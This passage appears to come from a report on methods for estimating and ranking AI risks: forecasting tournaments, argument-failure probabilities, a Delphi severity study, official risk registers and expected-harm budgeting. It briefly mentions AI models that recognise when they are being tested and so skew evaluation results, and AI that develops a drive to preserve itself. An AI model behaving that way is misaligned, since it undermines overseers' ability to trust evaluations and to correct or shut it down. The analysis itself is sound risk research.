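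The human specialists expected AI to increase losses by much more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. The published range therefore probably understates how unsure informed people are. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. Their method is more useful for showing where experts disagree and which step of an attack is the bottleneck. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also recommends this use.

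Small errors compound in a model like this. If each of the nine steps were a tenth more likely than estimated, so that 60% became 66%, the chance of a successful attack would be 2.4 times as high. A long chain of steps can also make a harm look too unlikely, because it is easy to forget alternative ways to complete a step. A gang with two independent ways in, each with a 60% chance of working, gets in 84% of the time. Other simplifications push the estimate up. Murray and colleagues did not model improved defences and assumed that criminals could get past an AI model's safeguards.

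Researchers can at least check a ransomware model against outside data. Scaled up to all such criminals, this model implies ransom payments of roughly $600 million a year, and the analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. Anterola and colleagues applied a similar method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too weak to support a numerical estimate.

The same arithmetic works on a theoretical argument. Carlsmith assigned probabilities to six premises of the power-seeking argument and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Each probability was his own judgment, and he had no data comparable to the ransom payments to check it against.

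### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

The range from a risk model covers uncertainty about its inputs, but the model itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for this. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster, they point out, has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Call the disaster X, and let A stand for the argument's being sound. Then:

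P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument fails.

Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of losing control of AI. A sceptical official thinks the argument is only 10% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 0.1% if it is unsound. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0509, or about 5.1%, so the official should take it seriously despite thinking the argument is probably wrong. To get below 1% without changing the other numbers, the official would have to think the argument less than about 2% likely to be sound, and it would usually be easier to dispute the 50%.

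Suppose a report arguing for safety puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report is 99.9% likely to be sound, and would put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand if it is not. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the small chance that the report is unsound.

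One in a thousand is a modest estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can enter through the background theory, the model built on it or the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

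Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety paper used an argument of about 30 steps to put a particular danger at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to measure. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed that the planet's survival so far was weaker evidence of safety than the paper assumed, because nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist speaking of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for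 a black-hole disaster at a later collider, but no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), because it is hard to say how likely a disaster is if the best available argument about it fails. If the reader of the safety report had estimated it at one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, the overall probability would have been about one in 90 million. The formula organises people's credences but cannot supply the evidence for them. It does help people avoid the common mistakes of treating a refuted argument for danger as proof of safety and treating a safety report's headline figure as the whole risk.

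A second, independent argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. Companies therefore often cite several reasons for thinking a model is safe, such as limited capability, good behaviour in tests and monitoring. But this only helps if the reasons fail independently. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its test results could be misleading about both its capabilities and its behaviour.

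### Forecasting tournaments

Most estimates of the risk of losing control of AI come from asking people. The largest attempt to do this carefully was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI or pandemics, and half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved the accuracy of others' forecasts.

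Months of discussion did little to bring the experts' and superforecasters' estimates closer. In the tournament's main report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between the groups. Both badly underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. One of those results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025 and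 to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

The experts' better forecasts about AI are only weak evidence that they are also closer to the truth about extinction. The four AI results were closely related, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may simply have expected technology to move fast, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Across all participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

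Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Anyone forecasting an extrapolated harm should therefore have a good reason for departing from the trend. A theory-based harm has no trend to use, and a rule that predicts no change will always miss the first catastrophe.

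The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly can help separate real changes of mind from noise. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so better agreement would remove only part of the variation.

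One of the events the panel forecast has already happened. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The experts probably did not expect this so soon, since a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years would be only 4% a year, but an early success does not refute their forecast.

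In 2026 the panel also forecast the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, alongside smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Researchers can score some of these forecasts much sooner than others. Software can also make such forecasts cheaper. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on a standard set of questions. That is good evidence about ordinary questions, but neither AI systems nor people have past human extinctions to learn from.

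### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind estimates of existential risk from AI. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own that people could always switch off, while the other saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups disagree about the premises of the power-seeking argument, so it is not surprising that they arrive at very different probabilities. The experts agreed more on whether the subject deserves attention, with 77% saying that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

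Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among participants who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. About 63% of participants had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal.

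The survey does not establish that unfamiliarity causes the scepticism. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded. Field also randomly assigned participants to read different passages, some of which argued for taking the risk seriously, and their views barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, a good explanation should have had more effect, although one short passage is a weak test.

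Clusters like these make averages misleading. If half of a panel puts the probability at 0.1% and the other half puts it at 10%, the average is about 5%, which nobody on the panel believes. An official would learn more from a separate figure for each group and the premise they disagree on, because later evidence might show whether that premise is true.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

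In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They wrote that there are no comparable past events to count and no well-tested theory from which to calculate an answer. That leaves subjective judgement, which they regard as feelings turned into numbers. They also argued that governments should not restrict what people do on the basis of a guess, because they owe people a justification.

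The tournament was supposed to help people choose between extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38%. A good forecasting record does not settle that choice, because the usual scoring methods hardly distinguish between small probabilities. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome to get the penalty. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who said 3% loses 0.0009 points and one who said 0.38% loses about 0.00001. Over a few dozen ordinary questions, that difference is lost among much larger errors.

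The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, members of the public gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". The institute later wrongly reported that its expert panel gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. It had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that such progress had happened. It corrected the report after critics pointed out the error, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

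*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when doing nothing is an option, there is no alternative to using imprecise and contested probabilities. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings, and which broke apart soon afterwards. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The comparison makes AI forecasts look somewhat better supported than they are, since the engineers had inspected damaged seals from earlier flights. But it does show that a lack of good statistics is no reason to proceed as if the risk were zero.

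The objection that nobody can justify an estimate of 10% also applies to an estimate of 0.01%, and an official who ignores the risk is acting on something like the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise choosing policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, and better computer security is an obvious candidate. But it does not settle whether to halt the training of a powerful model, which would give up a lot for little gain if the danger were negligible and might be well worth doing if the danger were 10%.

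Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a precise extinction probability should not decide a policy by itself. Their criticism is weaker against rough ranges, and much weaker against estimates of harms such as ransomware, where researchers can check some of the inputs.

### Using ranges instead of single numbers

An *imprecise probability* is a range that a person gives because the evidence does not justify anything more exact. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks there is a 25% to 50% chance that a model will produce inaccurate information. The evaluator considers this at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip. In the ransomware model's 90% range, some values are more likely than others, but someone who gives an imprecise probability does not claim to know which part of the range is most likely.

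The argument-failure formula works with ranges too. Suppose the official now thinks the argument for losing control is between 2% and 20% likely to be sound, and that the risk is 10% to 50% if it is sound and 0.01% to 0.1% if it isn't. Using all the low values gives an overall risk of about 0.2%, and using all the high ones gives about 10%.

Such a wide range can still settle some comparisons. A harm with a probability of 20% to 30% over the same period is more likely than this one, whichever values within the ranges are correct. A harm with a probability of 1% to 5% might be more or less likely, so an official who put either one first would be relying on something other than the evidence about likelihood. Using ranges makes this uncertainty visible, but it will often fail to produce a ranking in the cases where people most want one.

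The ends of the range are also credences, so a nervous forecaster can make the range so wide that it can hardly be wrong, and an overconfident one can make it too narrow. Wilson and colleagues recommend that assessors also say whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong, moderate or weak, and explain their data and main assumptions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a simplified risk score can end discussion too early, especially when one risk covers several possible scenarios. Labelling the strength of knowledge reduces that danger and takes little extra work. An official could see from the label, for instance, that a 5% based on a disputed argument could change a great deal after one good experiment, unlike a 5% based on thousands of insurance claims.

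## Putting unlike harms on one severity scale

Two harms that each have a 5% probability deserve equal attention only if they are equally bad. A stolen pension, a leaked medical record and a rigged election have no common unit, so anyone who ranks them has to supply one. The usual tool is a severity scale, which lists a few levels from trivial to disastrous, with examples of each.

### What a common scale needs

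The scale's *categories* are the harms being compared. They should not overlap, and a cause should not appear beside its own effect, or the same damage will count twice. *Anchors* are concrete descriptions of each severity level, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, so that two people who write "severe" mean roughly the same thing. A *time horizon* sets the period that the ratings cover, which matters because almost anything is more likely to happen in ten years than in two. *Exchange rates* set how much of one kind of damage is as bad as a given amount of another, such as how many stolen dollars equal one death.

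Anyone who puts a number of deaths and a sum of money on the same level of a severity scale has set an exchange rate between them, which a reader can find by dividing the money by the number of deaths. People dislike stating these rates, and most scales leave them out.

### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to place the 24 risk subdomains of the AI Risk Repository on one scale. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity. Between rounds, they were shown anonymously how others had answered and why, and could revise their own answers.

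Each level has anchors for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Here are the anchors for three of these areas, slightly shortened.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
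| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

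The experts answered for the five years to late 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

### Several orders from one panel

Under business as usual, the experts on average put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity.

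| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

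The five averages differ by only 0.05, while the chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. Which risks make the list can also depend on the measure used. AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, is not among the top five by average severity, but its chance of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, well above the figure for false information.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose experts spread their points over two harms as follows.

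| | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Harm B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.5 |

The averages are identical, but only Harm B can end in catastrophe. An agency that exists to prevent disasters should look at the catastrophic column, because it would learn almost nothing from the average.

Saeri and colleagues also let every expert pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may vote for whatever is most salient outside their own field, or may care about something the scale does not capture. The second explanation is plausible here, because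 none of the scale's ten areas obviously covers emotional dependence, lost skills or weakened relationships. AI welfare, meaning possible harm to AI systems themselves, fit the scale even less well, and the team left it out of the main charts for that reason.

The order changes again in the scenario with mitigations. Competitive dynamics drops to 7%, while environmental harm stays at 12%, level with dangerous capabilities and weapons. The size of each drop doesn't measure how much good policy could do. The team described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies, and a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 11%. The team also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the study doesn't rank them.

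### What counts as catastrophic

The study's catastrophic level begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The top of the severe level, at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, implies $10,000 per death. The top of the substantial level implies about $1 million per casualty. Nobody chose these rates on purpose, and they are hard to defend together. At $1 million per death, $100 billion is as bad as 100,000 deaths, so a financial harm can count as catastrophic when it is a tenth as bad as the smallest catastrophic loss of life.

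Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. They also raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap, and one participant asked what to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

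A bigger ambiguity is whether losses add up over the five years. In written comments, some experts treated the threshold as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the period, and argued that scams and cyberattacks had already passed it. Another wrote that a catastrophe would need widespread institutional collapse, so these experts were answering different questions. If losses are cumulative, a harm could count as "catastrophic" simply because it continues. For example, the Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-related fraud costs the United States $6.3 billion a year, which would reach about $31 billion in five years without any growth, and other countries' losses would add to that.

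Even a few experts reading the threshold cumulatively would raise the average a lot. If one expert in ten reads it that way and answers 90%, while the rest imagine a sudden disaster and answer 4%, the average is 12.6%. That is close to the published figure for false information, but nothing in the study shows that the figure arose this way.

One participant also asked whether to count all the harm involving AI or only the difference from a world without AI. Only the second is marginal risk, and the two could differ greatly for fraud or cybercrime.

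The experts in this study gave one set of probabilities per risk, covering all ten areas of harm. A 21% chance of catastrophe therefore does not mean a 21% chance of a million deaths, and nobody can work out how much of it came from deaths. Asking about deaths and money separately would have solved this but made the survey longer.

The catastrophic level also has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1 million people and one that kills all 8 billion both score 5. Someone whose main worry is extinction cannot use the scale to rate it above a smaller catastrophe, however confident they are.

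### How far the figures can be compared

Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of experts. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so environmental harm's place near the top of the ranking with mitigations depends on the ratings of 34 people. Specialists may know a risk best, but they may also have chosen their field because the risk worried them.

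The gaps between the leading risks are small compared with the sampling error. The 95% interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. The order of these risks could easily change with a different sample of experts. The intervals also don't measure whether the experts as a group are too worried.

Some of the categories overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of other harms, and one expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe releases. The probabilities therefore can't be added up. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if they were all routes to the same few disasters, it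 could be little more than 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined chance.

Forecasters give much lower probabilities for much larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. That death toll is 800 times their own threshold, and financial losses alone would not qualify, so the contrast does not prove that their experts exaggerated. They also compare their results with a Metaculus forecasting question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and find agreement within an order of magnitude. This is a generous test, since anything above about 2% is within an order of magnitude of 21%. US law defines a global catastrophic risk even more loosely, requiring significant harm to human civilisation at the global scale without giving a number.

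The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare. None of these has a base rate, whereas past cases of cybercrime can at least partly anchor an estimate. The study reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and this matters most where opinions are most spread out. Dangerous capabilities, which had the highest average estimate for catastrophe, is one of those risks.

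MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, goes further than this evidence allows when it states that most established risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The full paper makes much the same claim, citing guidelines from two American agencies that manage dams. A 10% chance would certainly be intolerable for a dam whose failure might flood a town, but a dam engineer's estimate concerns one structure and one kind of failure. The study's 10% is an average credence about an outcome that might be a million deaths or several years of scams.

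The study shows that people who specialise in very different AI risks expect serious damage from most of them. Its results make weapons and dangerous capabilities reasonable candidates for early attention, but they do not support a strict ranking from first to twenty-fourth.

### Where official rankings put AI

Governments and international bodies rank AI against wars, floods and recessions, and their choice of time horizon and scale can greatly change its rank. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked eighth among 33 global risks for 2026, thirtieth for the next two years and fifth for the next ten. No other risk climbed as many places between the two-year and ten-year lists.

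AI climbed from thirtieth in the two-year ranking to fifth in the longer-term one because respondents expect it to become more dangerous. That cannot explain why AI ranked so much higher for the current year than for the next two. The reason is probably a change of method. The World Economic Forum explains that the ranking for 2026 counts how many respondents named each risk, whereas the other rankings average everyone's severity scores from 1 to 7. Only 4% of respondents named AI, but with 33 options that was enough for eighth place. A risk ranks high on average severity only if most respondents consider it at least moderately severe.

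A risk's rank also depends on how the survey divides risks into categories. Misinformation ranked second and cyber insecurity sixth over the two-year horizon, and AI contributes to both. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's dangers either as distant or as part of more current risks such as these. If respondents counted AI's dangers under those other risks, moving AI-generated misinformation into the AI category would raise AI's rank even if the harm stayed the same.

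The British government handles AI differently. Its *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified assessment and covers 95 risks and linked scenarios. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, meaning the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and place it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The most severe consequences across seven dimensions, from human welfare to international order, determine the impact score. A risk that does moderate damage in all seven can therefore score lower on impact than one that does severe damage in only one.

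AI has no single place on this grid. The UK government treats its evolving impact as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses such risks by another method. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including fraud. Officials still have to show how AI worsens the sudden events on the grid, but its contribution is then included in entries such as cyberattacks and not shown separately.

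This makes sense for emergency planners, who need definite events to prepare for, but it suits loss of control over AI less well. Experts dispute whether that is a plausible worst case or a highly unlikely extreme, and officials have to settle the question before they can score the risk. A member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a Cabinet Office minister made no commitment and pointed to the analysis of chronic risks.

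The grid also uses two time horizons. Officials assess malicious risks over two years, because those threats change quickly, and all other risks over five. An event with a constant 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance of happening within two years, which puts it in the 1–5% band, but almost a 10% chance within five years, which puts it one band higher. An attack and an accident that are equally likely each year can therefore be placed in different bands.

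British planners also weigh deaths against money differently from the Delphi study. Their "moderate" impact covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties or costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. That implies at least £1 million per death, more than ten times the rate at the Delphi study's catastrophic threshold. A costly AI harm with no deaths or injuries would therefore rank higher in the Delphi study than in the British register, even if both teams agreed on the facts.

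### Why multiplying scores can mislead

The British guide plots likelihood and impact without multiplying them, but many people who use a risk matrix do multiply them, so a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 become a risk score of 12. The likelihood and impact scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them. Their product is therefore not a calculation of expected harm, although it looks like one.

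Multiplying likelihood and severity levels can rank a harm above another with a much larger expected loss. Under the British bands for likelihood and the Delphi study's levels for financial loss, a harm with a 10% chance of costing $10 million has a likelihood level of 4 and a severity level of 3, so it scores 12. A harm with a 0.5% chance of costing $100 billion has levels of 2 and 5, so it scores 10. The expected loss is $1 million for the first harm and $500 million for the second.

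The error arises because each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the probability by about five, and each step up the financial scale multiplies the loss by at least 100, while the scores rise by only one. Adding the scores would be somewhat better, since both scales grow by multiplication, but it gives a tie at 7, which is still wrong by a factor of 500. Someone who knows the underlying probabilities and losses should multiply those instead.

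Harms in the same cell can also have very different expected losses. A 5% chance of losing $100 billion and a 25% chance of losing $10 trillion get identical scores, though the expected loss from the second is 500 times larger. This understates rare but enormous harms the most, so the usual matrix tends to prioritise frequent, moderate harms such as fraud over catastrophic ones.

The Delphi study's average severity has the same weakness, because it counts the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. Harms A and B both averaged 3.5. If the four levels from minor to catastrophic represent typical losses of $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, the expected loss is about $0.5 billion for Harm A and $25 billion for Harm B. Money is not all that matters, and someone might reasonably use smaller steps. But the choice of steps decides the ranking,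 so whoever makes the scale ought to state and defend that choice.

### Ranking without numerical scores

Purely ordinal methods try to rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that numerical severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They cite evidence that editors of the AI Incident Database gave different severity ratings to the same incident, partly because the reports were incomplete. People may agree that a wrongful arrest is worse than an offensive advert but find it harder to agree that it is four times worse.

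One method takes harms from a public collection of AI incidents, asks people to order the types of harm by severity, and measures how each category's incidents are concentrated along that order. It adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The researchers compared the results with the Criticality Index, a cyber-risk measure that averages the ranks of recorded cases. Political and physical harms came out as the most urgent, and the urgency ranking stayed stable when the researchers varied the severity order and added errors to the data.

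That stability is an advantage over scores that change with the editor. However, an index that averages ranks still gives every step equal weight, so it still partly relies on the assumption about distances. The method also needs recorded incidents, so it cannot rank an irreversible loss of control, and its results depend on what the press chose to report.

A stricter ordinal test compares whole distributions. One harm ranks above another if it is at least as likely to reach each severity level, and more likely to reach at least one. This ranking holds under any scoring that gives worse levels higher scores. Suppose Harm C has a 50% chance of being severe and a 50% chance of being catastrophic. It ranks above both A and B on this test, whether catastrophic counts as slightly worse than severe or a thousand times worse.

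The test cannot rank A and B themselves, because Harm A is certain to be at least substantial while Harm B has only a 75% chance of that, but only B can be catastrophic. Many comparisons between a well-documented harm and a feared disaster have the same problem. To rank such a pair, somebody has to decide how much worse a catastrophe is than severe damage, which more incident reports will not settle.

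## Ranking by expected harm

To rank a documented harm against a feared disaster, one can weight the deaths each might cause by their probability, which gives the expected harm. Philosophers call the general rule expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe it in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* as the most common standard for comparing simple gambles.

### Why multiply

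Ranking by expected harm takes account of both probability and severity. Ranking by probability alone would put petty fraud above nuclear war, while an asteroid strike would outrank nearly everything if only severity counted. Expected harm also keeps the actual sizes of the harms, which a five-level scale loses.

The best practical argument for the rule is that it does well over many decisions. Suppose a health ministry can repeatedly choose between saving 10 lives for certain and taking a one-in-ten chance of saving 200. Over 100 such choices, the safe option saves 1,000 people. The gambles save 2,000 on average, with only about a 2% chance of saving fewer than 1,000.

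This argument is weaker for a harm that can happen only once, such as human extinction, because there are no repeated cases to average over. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that countless people make decisions that affect how the world goes, so maximising expected value could still be a good policy for all of them together. This reply works if they are dealing with many unrelated risks. But if they are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe, they succeed or fail together, so their results don't average out.

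The rule is also risk-neutral. A 2% chance of a million deaths counts as much as 20,000 certain deaths, though many people would do more to avoid the first. Maximin, which compares options only by their worst possible outcomes, is an extreme form of that preference.

### Three harms in order

Here is an invented example covering ten years. It counts only deaths, and only among people alive now.

| Harm | Kind of evidence | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths |
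|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Observed | 20,000 | Near certain | 20,000 |
| B | Extrapolated | 1 million | 5% | 50,000 |
| C | Theory-based | 8 billion | 1% | 80 million |

Harm C comes first, with 4,000 times the expected deaths of Harm A. It stays ahead of A until its probability falls below 20,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 400,000, so experts who put its probability at 0.38% and at 3% both rank it first. The order of A and B is much less secure, because B drops below A if its probability is under 2%. An expert who gives B a 1% chance therefore ranks it below A, while one who gives it a 5% chance ranks it above.

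C ranks first even if we are very sceptical of the argument for it. If that argument has only one chance in a thousand of being sound, and a sound argument would make the disaster only 10% likely, the probability is still 1 in 10,000. That gives 800,000 expected deaths, 40 times as many as A. The rule can therefore put the harm with the weakest evidence first, even when that evidence is very poor. Many people take this as a sign that something is wrong with the rule. It might also mean that people are too relaxed about small chances of losing everything.

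### Three measures in order

A funder can pay for a programme that reduces a harm, but not for the harm's complete removal. Suppose one budget would cover any one of these three programmes.

| Programme against | What it achieves | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cuts deaths by 10% | 2,000 |
| B | Cuts the probability by a twentieth, from 5% to 4.75% | 2,500 |
| C | Cuts the probability by one part in 100,000, from 1% to 0.99999% | 800 |

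Now B comes first and C last, even though C is 1,600 times as large as B in expectation.

The last row depends on a number nobody can measure. A pilot study could compare deaths from A in places with and without the programme. For B, researchers could at least test whether a safeguard stops people who are trying to get round it. No trial could detect a fall from 1% to 0.99999%, so somebody has to guess how much a year of research, say, would contribute to solving the whole problem. If the true figure is one part in 10,000, the programme against C saves 8,000 expected lives and is easily the best. If it is one in a million, it saves 80. The programmes against B and C tie at one part in 32,000, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show with confidence whether the true figure is above or below that.

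So weak evidence affects the ranking of C through both the probability of the harm and the effect of the remedy. People who argue about AI risk spend far more time on the probability. A funder choosing between these programmes needs to know the remedy's effect just as much, because a tenfold error in either changes the expected lives saved by a factor of ten.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

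In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies expected harm to a national budget. American agencies value a *statistical life* at about $10 million, meaning they will spend up to that much to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person.

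What society should actually spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%. δ is the risk of extinction, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones regards 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for L as low values. With these values, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income on safety.

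In the full model, the risk falls as spending rises, with each extra dollar achieving less than the last. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk if society does nothing. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The baseline also ignores future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

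| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
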